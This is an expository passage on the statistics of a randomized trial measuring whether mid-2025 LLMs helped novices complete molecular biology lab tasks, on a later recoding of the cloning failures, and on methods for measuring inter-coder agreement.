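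Cell culture gave the clearest difference between the arms. Success was 1.25 times as common in the LLM arm, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.62 and a one-sided p-value of 0.059. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that the model lowers success, would roughly double that p-value. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement of 35 sessions, 79.7% of the LLM arm and 62.5% of the internet arm succeeded, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But having a model may affect who keeps attending, so a comparison restricted to regular attenders loses some of the protection of random assignment. The arms lost almost the same number of people, 13 and 12, but the kinds of people lost may have differed. The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks.

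More than half of the novices in the internet arm succeeded at cell culture without AI or a teacher. They had eight weeks, online resources and unlimited attempts. Biologists usually learn sterile technique, and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, from a mentor, so a lack of tacit knowledge might have kept novices from succeeding.

### Pooling the tasks

Because so few people finished most of the tasks, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five together. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight. The model included a skill level for each participant and used data from the other tasks to inform each task's estimate, which pulls noisy estimates toward the average.

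For a "typical" task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval and an 85.5% probability that LLM access helps at all.

The same analysis put the risk ratio for completing the full core sequence at 1.32, although the raw ratio is 0.79. The two fall on opposite sides of 1 because the pooled estimate uses results from all five tasks, four of which favored the LLM arm, while the raw ratio is based on the nine participants who finished the sequence. Pooling makes sense if an LLM's effect on one laboratory task is a good guide to its effect on another. The LLM arm did slightly worse at cloning, which gives some reason to doubt that.

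The word "typical" also needs care, because the calculation treats the five tasks as a sample from a wider population of tasks, although the researchers picked them. The upper end of the interval, 2.6-fold, is probably more useful than the 1.42 estimate. An average effect much above that looks unlikely for novices like these using the LLMs of mid-2025.

### Milestones and time to success

The milestones gave the researchers a first measure of partial progress. The LLM arm reached them more often on three of the four tasks with published rates. The largest relative gap was in RNA measurement, where 14 people reached the milestone with LLMs and 7 without. None of these differences was statistically significant. Most milestones also came late in a task, so they could not distinguish people who had nearly reached them from people who had never started.

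A milestone also can't locate failures if people can finish the task without reaching it, as happened in virus production. In the LLM arm, 14 people succeeded at the task but only 10 reached its milestone, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. The milestone and the final target were different measurements, and the researchers had lowered the threshold for success fivefold after the trial, though before they learned who was in which arm.

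Hong and colleagues also looked at when people succeeded, using Kaplan–Meier curves, which medical researchers use to plot survival. Here the curve shows the share of an arm that has succeeded by each day. Whenever someone succeeds, the method multiplies the share who have not yet succeeded by 1 − d/n, where d is the number who succeed at that moment and n is the number still trying just before it. People who leave the trial count in n until they leave.

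Half of the LLM arm had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, and half of the internet arm by about day 45. To compare the whole curves, the researchers calculated the average number of days a person went without succeeding, up to the end of the trial. The average was 33.3 days in the LLM arm and 39.3 in the internet arm, a difference of six days with a 95% interval from one to eleven.

The six-day difference between the arms reflects both how many people succeeded and how quickly, because the average counts everyone who never succeeded as taking the full 53 days. A rough calculation that ignores people who left early puts the average success at about day 24 in the LLM arm and day 28 in the internet arm. By that estimate, more than half of the difference comes from more people succeeding, and the rest from people succeeding sooner. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so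 the researchers treat these times as a sign of general efficiency and not as the speed of any one task.

The LLM arm also needed fewer attempts to succeed, with a median of three against four for cell culture and five against eight for pipetting. These medians leave out people who never succeeded.

### How far each person got

For a finer measure, the researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and recorded the furthest one each participant reached. The early steps were administrative: starting the task, requesting materials, requesting the correct materials. The later ones were laboratory results of increasing difficulty, up to full success. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the LLM arm than of the internet arm had got that far. The exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17, without explaining the difference.)

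Because the steps are cumulative, a lead at 21 or more of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than that many heads in 22 separate coin tosses, which would happen by chance about once in 180,000 tries. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the first four, so a few extra people who go far will put their arm ahead at every step. In the extreme case where each task's steps rise and fall together, there is only one toss per task, and four heads in four tosses happens once in 16 tries. Even those four tosses are not independent, since the same people did all the tasks.

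Participants could also pass some of the steps easily without making progress. The first step required only that they report having started, and another only that they request materials, whether or not these were the right ones. The LLM arm submitted its first requests for the cloning task sooner than the internet arm but requested the correct materials at about the same rate, so part of its early lead on that task may have reflected activity rather than competence. The label "correct" was itself generous, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later recoded that step from participants' notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026).

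To turn the steps into a single comparison for each task, Hong and colleagues used ordinal regression. An ordinal outcome has ranked categories with no fixed distance between them. Step 4 is further than step 3, but nobody can say that the move from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the move from 1 to 2. The usual version of the method, which they used, is the proportional-odds model. If Y is the furthest step a person reaches, then for every step k

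log [ P(Y ≥ k) / P(Y < k) ] = αₖ + βL

where L is 1 for someone in the LLM arm and 0 for someone in the internet arm. The expression inside the brackets is the odds of getting at least as far as step k. Each step has its own αₖ, which reflects how hard it is to reach, but there is only one β for the whole task. The odds ratio is e^β, and the model assumes that it is the same at every step.

Suppose the odds ratio is 1.5. If half of the internet arm reaches a step, the odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives 60% in the LLM arm. If only 10% of the internet arm reaches a step, the same odds ratio gives 14.3%. The number of extra people therefore depends on how many reach the step in the internet arm, and an odds ratio of 1.5 doesn't mean that 50% more people reach it.

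This method uses everyone's progress, including that of people who fail. When researchers reduce a ranked outcome to pass or fail, they lose information. The protocol for a review of medical trials, *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* (2023), cites a finding that this raises the variance of the estimated odds ratio by 25% to 50%, so a trial would need that many more participants to compensate. Avoiding that increase is a considerable saving for a study that cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, figures that Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, gives in a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026).

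The method's assumption that the odds ratio is the same at every level is harder to defend. Uddin, Bashir and Kahan (2023), in *Evaluating whether the proportional odds models to analyse ordinal outcomes*, examined the method's use in COVID-19 trials and noted that there is generally no statistical or biological reason to expect this.

The trial's published rates allow a partial check of the assumption. In cell culture, the odds ratio is 1.7 for the milestone and 1.8 for full success, which fits the assumption well. In RNA measurement, the two figures are 2.2 and 1.6. In cloning, they are 1.3 and 0.8, on opposite sides of 1. With so few successes, that reversal could be chance, but if it is real, a single odds ratio for cloning would hide both an early benefit and a late disadvantage by averaging them.

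For each task, the researchers reported the posterior probability that the odds ratio is above 1, which is the probability of a positive effect given the data and the statistical assumptions. The four probabilities ranged from 81% to 96%. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. When the analysis starts with no strong preference for either direction, a posterior probability of 96% roughly corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.04, and 81% to a p-value of about 0.19. A high probability also doesn't imply a large effect, since an odds ratio of 1.05 counts as positive. The step records make it fairly likely that LLM access helped people get somewhat further, which the count of finishers could not have shown.

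### When the arms are no longer comparable

The step analysis included all 153 participants, counting those who never started a task as having reached step zero. Comparing the arms at a late step only among the people who reached it can mislead, because those people may differ between arms.

A paper on heart-disease trials, *A DAG-based comparison of interventional effect underestimation*, has a numerical example that carries over to this setting. Suppose each arm has 1,800 people, half of them more able and half less able. In the internet arm, where people have no model, two thirds of the more able and one third of the less able pass the first step. In the LLM arm, four fifths and one half do. That leaves 900 people in the internet arm and 1,170 in the LLM arm. The more able make up 67% of those remaining in the internet arm but only 62% in the LLM arm, because the model helped more of the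 less able people pass.

Now suppose the model makes no difference at the second step, where two thirds of the more able and one third of the less able pass in both arms. Among those who reach it, 500 of 900 pass in the internet arm (55.6%) and 630 of 1,170 in the LLM arm (53.8%). A researcher who looked only at these people would conclude that the model slightly lowered the pass rate at the second step. Of everyone who started, 28% pass the second step in the internet arm and 35% in the LLM arm, which correctly shows that the model got more people through.

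The cloning task may contain a real case of this. In the internet arm, 14 of the 18 people who reached the milestone went on to succeed (78%), compared with 12 of 22 in the LLM arm (55%). The four extra people who reached it in the LLM arm may have been weaker participants who would not have got there without an LLM, which could explain the lower rate even if LLMs don't hold people back at the end. The gap could also be due to chance, since one this large would arise about 19% of the time if the true rates were equal.

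Selection can also distort a comparison that appears to favor LLMs. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and 53 people in the LLM arm did so, compared with 42 in the internet arm. Of these, 14 people in the LLM arm (26%) and 9 in the internet arm (21%) succeeded at virus production. The LLM arm's overall success rate was 1.54 times the internet arm's, which is the product of 1.25 at cell culture and 1.23 afterwards. The 1.25 and 1.54 compare the full randomized arms, but the 1.23 compares only people who had succeeded at cell culture, and those two groups may have differed in other ways. It is therefore unclear from the records whether LLMs helped with virus production itself or only let more people try it.

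Statisticians can partly address this by estimating the effect only among people who would have reached the late step in either arm. *Engaging rural communities in Bangladesh to address antimicrobial resistance* (2025), the protocol for a public-health trial, specifies this method because some of the trial's questions make sense only to people who know what an antibiotic is, and the program being tested may change who knows. Each person is in only one arm, so nobody can observe who would have reached the step in both, and the estimate depends on assumptions about who they are. Letting every participant attempt every part, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended, avoids the problem without these assumptions.

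### Gates, choices and a crowded schedule

Active Site's tasks were only partly divided in that way. Pipetting came first, and people who had not reached its milestone could move on after ten days of trying. The researchers introduced this milestone on the second day, when they saw how few people were meeting the original standard. Cloning was open early because it takes a long time, while RNA measurement did not open until session 23 of 39.

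Within these limits, participants chose what to work on. A person recorded as never starting RNA measurement may have found it impossible to begin, or may have been busy with cloning for the last three weeks. The step record is the same in both cases, but only the first would be a failure point. This problem affects the RNA measurement figures most, because the low success rates could reflect the task's late release as much as its difficulty.

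Participants also had to split their time among the tasks. Someone who finished cell culture early had more time for everything else, so LLM help with one task could improve results on another where the LLM gave no help. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of LLM help on a single task from the effects of difficulty, timing, prerequisites and people's choices. Random assignment supports only the overall conclusion that giving novices access to these LLMs, under this schedule, probably moved them further along several tasks.

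The models available to the LLM arm also changed during the trial. GPT-5 became available on August 7, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, days before the end. Participants therefore did much of the work on the later steps with newer models than they had used earlier.

The trial also did not test everything a person would have to do in practice. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning.

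### How participants used the models

People in the LLM arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Forty percent never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment.

Heavier users did not clearly do better. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyze, an increase of one standard deviation in tokens per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). For uploaded images, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, where more use brings more benefit.

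The intervals are too wide to conclude much either way, and participants chose how much to use the models. People whose cells kept dying would have had more to ask about, so they may have sent more prompts than people whose cells were thriving. In that case, the correlation could still be zero even if the models helped everyone who used them. Measuring a dose-response effect properly would require randomly assigning different amounts or kinds of use.

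Scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture better than usage did. A one-standard-deviation increase in score was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success, and the ratio was similar in both arms. The results show no sign that LLM access made up for differences in reasoning ability, but the trial was too small to rule this out.

Participants were lukewarm about the models. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Video is better than text at conveying tacit knowledge, such as how to hold, pour or look at something. But the result doesn't establish that YouTube was more helpful than LLMs as a group, because people who found LLMs useful could split their votes among several of them.

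Between week 2 and week 8, participants in the LLM arm became less convinced that the models were helping, while those in the internet arm became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so the researchers infer that the LLM arm had run into limitations of the models and was not simply worn down by hard tasks. That is plausible, but the work had also changed by week 8, and people may have been judging the models on harder tasks than in week 2. Such ratings are also partly guesswork, since the internet arm's rose even though it could not use LLMs.

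Righetti points out that a trial like this measures a model's ability combined with people's skill at using it, and that many participants may be slow to learn. If so, the trial would understate how much the same models could help practiced users. The usage data can't confirm this, because the number of tokens and images measures how much people asked but not how well.

The chat transcripts show that participants readily got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, the task where the LLM arm's advantage was clearest. In cloning, where they needed the models to analyze DNA sequences and recommend particular materials, the models frequently gave wrong answers. That would explain why the LLM arm asked for materials sooner but wasn't right more often, and it would mean that at least some of the trouble came from the advice rather than the novices' lab skills.

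## Tracing failures through transcripts and notebooks

Hong and colleagues coded 56 novices in the LLM arm of Active Site's trial as requesting the correct materials for the cloning task, but only 12 of them succeeded. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, re-examined the records and found that 27 of the 56 had used the wrong materials or method in their last attempt, which would have failed however skilled they were. Lack of practical skill therefore doesn't explain all 44 failures, although the original step records indicated that most of the novices in that arm who started the task got past the choice of materials and then failed in the laboratory.

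The team rebuilt participants' timelines from the study's metadata, read their conversations with the LLMs, and checked the laboratory notebooks for what they had used. Transcripts show what a model recommended and notebooks show what a participant did, but neither alone shows whether the participant acted on the model's advice. Timelines help connect the two, because advice can only have influenced choices that came after it.

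Rodriguez and colleagues first examined a decision that people make entirely at a computer. Participants had the sequences of 17 pieces of DNA and of two target products, and had to decide which pieces to join and by what method. Everything later in the task depended on this decision. The researchers also expected an LLM to get it right if it had enough context, and they could check the result fairly easily in the notebooks.

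Those are sensible reasons for looking at this decision first, but they also make it unusual. Errors of choice, such as using the wrong materials, are easier to find in notebooks than errors of technique, which usually leave no written trace. And because the researchers picked a decision where they expected LLMs to be useful, its failure rate is a poor guide to how often bad advice spoiled other parts of the trial.

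### From materials requested to materials used

The trial's original coding was generous because it counted a request as correct if the right pieces of DNA were among those requested. Many people had requested several pieces, and someone who asked for all 17 would have passed without having to identify the right ones.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what the researchers in any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims the measurement supports. Here the researchers measured what people asked for, which is a reasonable marker of progress through the task but doesn't show that people knew which pieces to use.

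Rodriguez and colleagues instead coded what each person used in their last attempt to join the pieces before they gave up or the trial ended. The table compares the results for the LLM arm.

| | Trial's coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| People in the LLM arm | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right components | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded at the task | 12 | 12 |
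| Success rate after a correct choice | 12/56 = 21% | 12/29 = 41% |

Both columns have the same number of successes. The success rate nearly doubles because the recoding removes from the denominator people whose final attempts could not have worked.

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 did not succeed. In the trial's coding, 4 of those failures occurred in choosing materials and 44 in the laboratory. After recoding, 31 occurred in choosing materials (27 people chose the wrong components and 4 the wrong method) and 17 in the laboratory. The other 17 people in the arm never requested materials, so neither bad advice about components nor poor technique can explain why they stopped. Some may have been busy with other tasks.

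A rough calculation shows how much the recoding changes the search for a bottleneck. If all 60 people had made a workable choice and then succeeded in the laboratory at the same rate as those who actually made one, the expected number of successes would rise from 12 to only about 13 under the trial's coding, but to about 25 under the recoding. If nobody's choice had changed but everyone who chose correctly had done flawless laboratory work, there would have been 56 successes under the trial's coding and 29 under the recoding.

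Practical skill therefore still matters a great deal after the recoding, but a second obstacle is roughly as large. Under the trial's coding, practical skill had looked like almost the only obstacle among people who had started.

### How firm the 41% is

Rodriguez and colleagues write that the success rate at the hands-on step "could be as high as 41%". The hedge is necessary because, as they acknowledge, nobody can tell whether the 31 people who chose wrongly would have failed in the laboratory anyway. If a fraction q of those 31 would have succeeded with a workable choice, the rate for all 60 would be (12 + 31q)/60. That is 41% if they would have done as well as the other 29, 30% if one in five would have succeeded, and 20% if none would.

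The true rate is probably below 41%. Someone who compares sequences carefully, or notices that a model's answer doesn't fit the task, may also be more careful at the bench. The 29 people who chose well would then be better than average at the laboratory work too. (The figure isn't a strict ceiling, since the people who chose badly could have had better hands, but there is little reason to expect that.)

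Coding only the last attempt may also raise the figure. Someone might begin with the right pieces, make a laboratory mistake, wrongly blame the pieces and switch to others. The recoding would count this as a failure of choice, although a practical mistake came first. If 10 of the 31 had made a workable choice in some earlier attempt, the success rate among everyone who had ever made one would be 12 out of 39, or 31%. The rule can also lower the figure, because someone who found the right combination only in the final days had little time to make it work.

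Chance adds more uncertainty. With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval around 41% runs from about 26% to 59%.

Calling this the success rate of a single hands-on step is also a little misleading, because participants had four more stages to complete after choosing their materials, and success required two products that matched their targets exactly, apart from a few permitted variations. The trial's milestone for the task required only one product and allowed small errors, and 22 people in the LLM arm reached it. If all 22 were among the 29 with a workable choice, about three quarters of that group got at least one product nearly right. Some of the 17 laboratory failures may therefore have been near misses.

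Even with these problems, 41% is a better estimate of how people did in the laboratory than 21%, because nearly half of the people used to calculate the lower figure made a final attempt that no laboratory skill could have saved.

### Whether wrong advice caused the wrong choices

After reading the transcripts, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that LLMs frequently gave incorrect advice. This advice plausibly led people to choose the wrong materials, but those choices could also have had other causes. People in the LLM arm could consult several models at once and search the web, so they may have got the idea from another source. Some may have ignored a correct answer. Others might have chosen badly even without advice, in which case the model failed to help them but did no harm.

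The details of a conversation can make one explanation of a failure more likely than another. If someone choosing from 17 pieces used exactly the same wrong ones that a model had just recommended, the choice probably came from the model. This isn't conclusive, because a novice and a model might make the same easy mistake independently.

The researchers expected a model to answer correctly only when it had sufficient context, and a novice may not know what context to supply. If someone leaves out the sequences and the model guesses, both have contributed to the wrong advice. An uplift study counts the result whatever the cause, but knowing the cause helps predict what would change the result. Training people to ask better questions could fix the problem without a new model. A model that asks for the missing information could also fix it.

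A wrong choice also had to go uncorrected until the last attempt. Participants could send in products for sequencing every day, and Active Site returned the results within 24 hours. The results could show people that they had joined the wrong pieces, but only if they had made a product to send. The 31 people whose final choice could not have worked had not corrected their mistake by then using the models, the web or any results they received.

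This fits Hong and colleagues' earlier explanation that novices may lack the background to recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. An expert given the same bad advice might have lost only a few minutes.

### The trial authors' own reading

Rodriguez and colleagues say that their finding complicates the conclusions Hong and colleagues drew from their trial. That seems a little strong, because Hong and colleagues did not blame a lack of practical skill alone. They reported that the models often made errors in cloning, and concluded that difficulty in getting accurate answers had limited the models' usefulness. They also warned against using the trial to estimate the worst that leading models could do, partly because newer, specialized biology systems make fewer errors in sequence analysis.

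Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's summary for a wider audience, reports that LLMs helped modestly even on tasks that involve tacit knowledge. The clearest sign of a benefit came in cell culture, a hands-on task, while the models did badly on a problem that people could solve at a desk. Neither result fits the idea that AI helps with thinking but not with manual work.

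The reanalysis is a stronger challenge to people who took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. The trial report had described bad advice as one problem among several. The reanalysis mainly adds a count, which shows that an unworkable choice was the immediate obstacle for about two thirds of those who requested materials and failed.

Hong and colleagues suggested that people may learn laboratory technique better from demonstrations than from text, while Rodriguez and colleagues stressed the models' mistakes. Both could be right, since 17 people still failed after making a workable choice. Nine days before the reanalysis, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had argued on SecureBio's behalf, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that relying on people's lack of laboratory experience is a weak security strategy. Mak was an author of both. SecureBio's prior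 position doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a good reason for a second team to code the same notebooks.

### The missing comparison with the internet arm

The recoded counts cover only the LLM arm, so they show where people with LLMs failed but not how much the LLMs changed the failure rate. To measure that, researchers would need to know how often people in the internet arm made the same mistakes.

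Fourteen of the 76 people in the internet arm succeeded at cloning, so at least 14 must have made a workable choice. Beyond that, very different stories fit the published results:

| Internet arm: workable choices (assumed) | Share of the arm | Success rate afterwards | What the LLMs would have done to the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 14/20 = 70% | Improved it |
| 29 | 38% | 14/29 = 48% | Made no difference |
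| 40 | 53% | 14/40 = 35% | Made it worse |

In the LLM arm, 38% of people made a workable choice, and 41% of those people succeeded. If only 20 people in the internet arm chose well, the models helped with the choice despite their frequent errors, and something else lowered the LLM arm's success in the laboratory. If 40 did, the models made people's choices worse.

Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but they applied the generous rule to both. Replacing 56 with 29 would not fix that comparison, because it would hold the LLM arm to a stricter standard than the internet arm.

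The counts from one arm show that the models left plenty of room for improvement. Thirty-one people tried to join the pieces but ended with a choice that could not work. If a better model had corrected them, some of them would probably have finished, regardless of the results in the internet arm.

The effect of this on the trial's main result would also have depended on cell culture and virus production, which the endpoint required. Fourteen people in the LLM arm succeeded at both. If everyone in that arm had also succeeded at cloning, the number finishing all three tasks would have risen from 4 to 14, well above the 5 in the internet arm. It might have been somewhat higher if people had put the time saved on cloning into virus production. But better advice about materials alone could not have made everyone succeed at cloning.

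### Newer models and the same decision

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the models of mid-2025 with those of 2026. They report that the older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones do not, and handled low-quality prompts much worse. They conclude, in a passage quoted by Turner (2026) in *November 2026 links*, that the LLMs in the trial gave less help than a leading text-based model could have given in 2026. They infer that future studies might find greater uplift.

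The improvement in the models is plausible. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 published tests of LLMs on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the original effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened significantly. Most of the findings that had disappeared concerned failures of ability, such as arithmetic errors and invented citations. Choosing the wrong pieces of DNA seems to be a failure of this kind.

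The result on low-quality prompts may matter more for novices. METR recounts that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet the trial's LLM arm, which had access to o3, showed no clear advantage. Hong and colleagues attributed this partly to the fact that experts write the questions in such tests, using the right technical terms, while a novice may not know the terms or which details matter. If newer models can work out what a user means by a poorly worded question, novices could get more help without becoming better at prompting.

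If researchers test a newer model on decisions chosen from an earlier study because an older model got them wrong, the newer model is likely to look better partly by luck. LLMs can answer the same question differently each time, so even the older model might get some of those decisions right on a second try. A fair comparison therefore needs fresh answers from both models.

Researchers can use recorded prompts to test how a newer model answers particular questions from 2025, but they can't recreate the conversation that a participant would have had with it. A participant's fifth message responds to what the model wrote after the fourth, and a better answer early on might have led the person to ask something else.

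Better advice helps only if people ask for it, believe it, act on it and then do the practical work. By the earlier calculation, if all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice, between 12 and about 25 would have succeeded at cloning. The lower figure assumes that none of the 31 who had not made a workable choice could do the laboratory work, and the higher one that they would have done as well as the others. The internet arm had 14 successes, so fully correct choices might have produced anything from no uplift to a success rate about 1.75 times the internet arm's.

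Researchers would have to watch people work with the newer models to find out where in that range the answer lies. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind in a different field. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This was a programming task, so it can't indicate how much a newer model would help a novice in a laboratory. But METR compared what people achieved with each model, so the results include the effects of asking poor questions or ignoring good advice.

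## Whether different coders classify failures the same way

Rodriguez and colleagues recoded the cloning task by reading participants' notebooks and deciding what had gone wrong. Another reader might have decided differently. Researchers call this kind of sorting "coding" and write its rules in a codebook. If two people using the same codebook on the same records often disagree, the number of failures in each category depends partly on who did the coding.

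Several recent studies of AI agents, including agents that write software, describe this process in detail. Their coders face much the same problem as someone studying novices, because both must read a long record and name what went wrong.

### Making and applying a codebook

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined software problems that AI programming tools had failed to fix. Two researchers independently read 50 records and proposed categories, then met to merge overlapping ones and clarify vague definitions. This took about 100 hours of work and produced a codebook with nine categories.

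Four coders then went through 150 failed cases, with two people coding each case independently. They named one or more kinds of failure, marked the step where the decisive failure emerged, and noted its causes and effects. Pairs discussed any disagreements, and a senior researcher decided the cases they couldn't settle, which were fewer than 8% of cases. This stage took about 620 hours, or a little over four hours per case.

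Having two people code every case takes more work, so researchers may do it for only a sample. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and then divided the other 556 between them, so four fifths of the incidents had only one coder.

A codebook has to specify what a single code applies to (the unit of analysis), such as a whole attempt, one chat message or ten seconds of video. Liu and colleagues found 342 failures across 150 software problems, so "a third of failures" and "a third of problems" would be different claims.

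It also has to specify whether a unit can have more than one code. Wang and colleagues let coders assign every category that the evidence supported. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), a language model classified why an AI agent had failed to reproduce findings from US cancer data, and had to give exactly one main cause per failure. With a single-cause rule, the category counts add up to the number of failures. But if a novice gets vague advice and then carries it out badly, two coders could notice both problems and still disagree about which one to record.

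Coders are more likely to agree when definitions refer to things they can see. Wang and colleagues based each category on evidence in the source reports, not on guesses about intentions, and wrote criteria for telling similar categories apart. They needed more than 16 rounds of revision before the definitions stopped changing.

Coders usually train by coding practice records and comparing their answers, and they may come to share an understanding that never gets into the written rules. Wang and colleagues' two coders had revised the definitions together over several rounds before they measured their agreement, so newcomers with only the codebook might agree less often.

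### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of inter-coder agreement is the share of records that two coders put in the same category. But coders who guessed would also agree sometimes, especially if one category was very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here is an invented example in which two coders classify 100 failed episodes:

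| | Coder B: bad advice | Coder B: bad execution |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: bad advice | 40 | 15 |
| Coder A: bad execution | 15 | 30 |

The two coders agree on 70 of the 100 episodes, so observed agreement is 0.70. Each coder chose "bad advice" 55 times and "bad execution" 45 times. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.58.

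Two coders who disagree about 30 of 100 failed episodes could still each attribute 55% of the failures to bad advice, so matching totals are poor evidence of agreement. The final figure could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how the coders settled their disagreements.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

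Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two coders and records skipped by some of them, and it can count a small disagreement on a ranked scale as less serious than a large one. In this example, the expected disagreement is calculated from the coders' 200 pooled labels, of which 110 are "bad advice" and 90 are "bad execution". Two labels drawn at random from the pool differ with probability 2 × 110 × 90 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.497. The observed disagreement is 0.30, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.497 ≈ 0.40, almost the same as kappa.

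Liu and colleagues reported kappas of 0.72 to 0.77, above the 0.6 they cite as the conventional threshold for "substantial" agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommended a stricter threshold of 0.80 and said that values between 0.667 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. These thresholds are conventions, and how much disagreement matters depends on the conclusion researchers want to draw.

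Liu and colleagues' kappa range covers agreement on both the kind of failure and the step where it occurred. If coders chose among 50 equally likely steps, they would agree by chance only 2% of the time, and a kappa in that range would mean they picked the same step about 73% to 77% of the time. By that estimate, two trained coders with the same complete record would disagree about where the failure occurred in roughly one case in four.

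Random coding errors also make differences between study arms look smaller. Suppose the two coders in the invented example make mistakes independently and equally often. If they agree 70% of the time, each would be wrong about 18% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70). If the arms truly differed by 20 percentage points in how often bad advice caused failure, either coder's results would then show a difference of only about 13 points. Researchers would need roughly two and a half times as many failures to detect it.

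Agreement can also vary a lot between categories, which an average across all of them would hide. Wang and colleagues' kappas ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across kinds of failure. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an analysis of people's conversations with a chatbot about their careers, notes that its coders agreed least about a category called "challenge" and treats the findings about that category more cautiously.

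### When coders agree but are wrong

A high kappa means that coders applied a rule consistently, but the rule may measure the wrong thing. In the original coding of the cloning task, two coders could have agreed perfectly that 56 novices had requested the correct materials, even though only 33 used the correct components in their last attempt.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) ran into a similar problem. The paper leaves out a planned measurement because one of its labels turned out to track how far an AI agent's run had progressed rather than the property it was meant to capture. Having more coders apply the same label would not have fixed that.

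Coders can also share a bias because they know how an attempt ended. Someone who knows that a novice failed will look for a mistake and may see one in an ordinary decision. Liu and colleagues' coders read only failed cases and could see the test results. Their agreement about the decisive step doesn't rule out this bias, which could have pushed both coders toward the same step.

Coders who read only failures may also mistake a common behavior for a cause of failure. Suppose that 60% of the people who failed had followed a model's advice without checking it, and so had 60% of the people who succeeded. Following unchecked advice would not explain why some people failed, but a coder who read only the failures might conclude that it was a leading cause.

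Sato (2026) is unusually open about hindsight in *Repair as Representational Work*. The study uses 18 public accounts by people who built software with AI, and asks whether the AI was more likely to follow a correction that it could be checked against. Sato defined a "checkable" correction without referring to what the AI did next. But the accounts usually described the correction and the AI's response in the same passage, so the coders knew the response when they classified the correction. Sato concludes that the definition avoids circular reasoning but the coding may not, and that someone still needs to repeat the coding with the outcomes hidden.

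Hiding the outcome isn't always possible. A wrong choice of materials may become obvious only when a later test fails, so a coder who can't see that test may miss the error. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological data analysis, hides the outcome only partly. Its instructions for the model that does the coding remove the names of the AI systems and forbid words such as "failed" and "error" in the description of each attempt. But they also mark the low-scoring attempts and require causes of failure only for those.

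In an uplift study, coders should ideally not know the participant's arm either. Suppose both arms produced records like those in the invented example, with 30 ambiguous episodes in every 100. A coder who expected models to give bad advice might label all the ambiguous episodes "bad advice" in the LLM arm and "bad execution" in the internet arm. The coder would then attribute 70% of episodes to bad advice in the LLM arm and 40% in the internet arm, even though the records were alike. Two coders with the same expectation would agree with each other, so their agreement would not reveal the bias.

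Researchers can hide a participant's study arm from coders who judge a laboratory sample, but this is much harder with chat logs, which only the LLM arm has. Removing the chats would hide the arm but also remove the evidence of the model's advice. Notebooks may also reveal the arm if participants paste in text written by a model.

### Whether interpretive research should report agreement

Some qualitative researchers think agreement scores are the wrong standard for their work. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, argue that researchers create themes by interpreting the data rather than simply finding them there. Two people could therefore read an interview differently and both learn something useful. On this view, a high agreement score may show only that the researchers had trained each other to code the same way.

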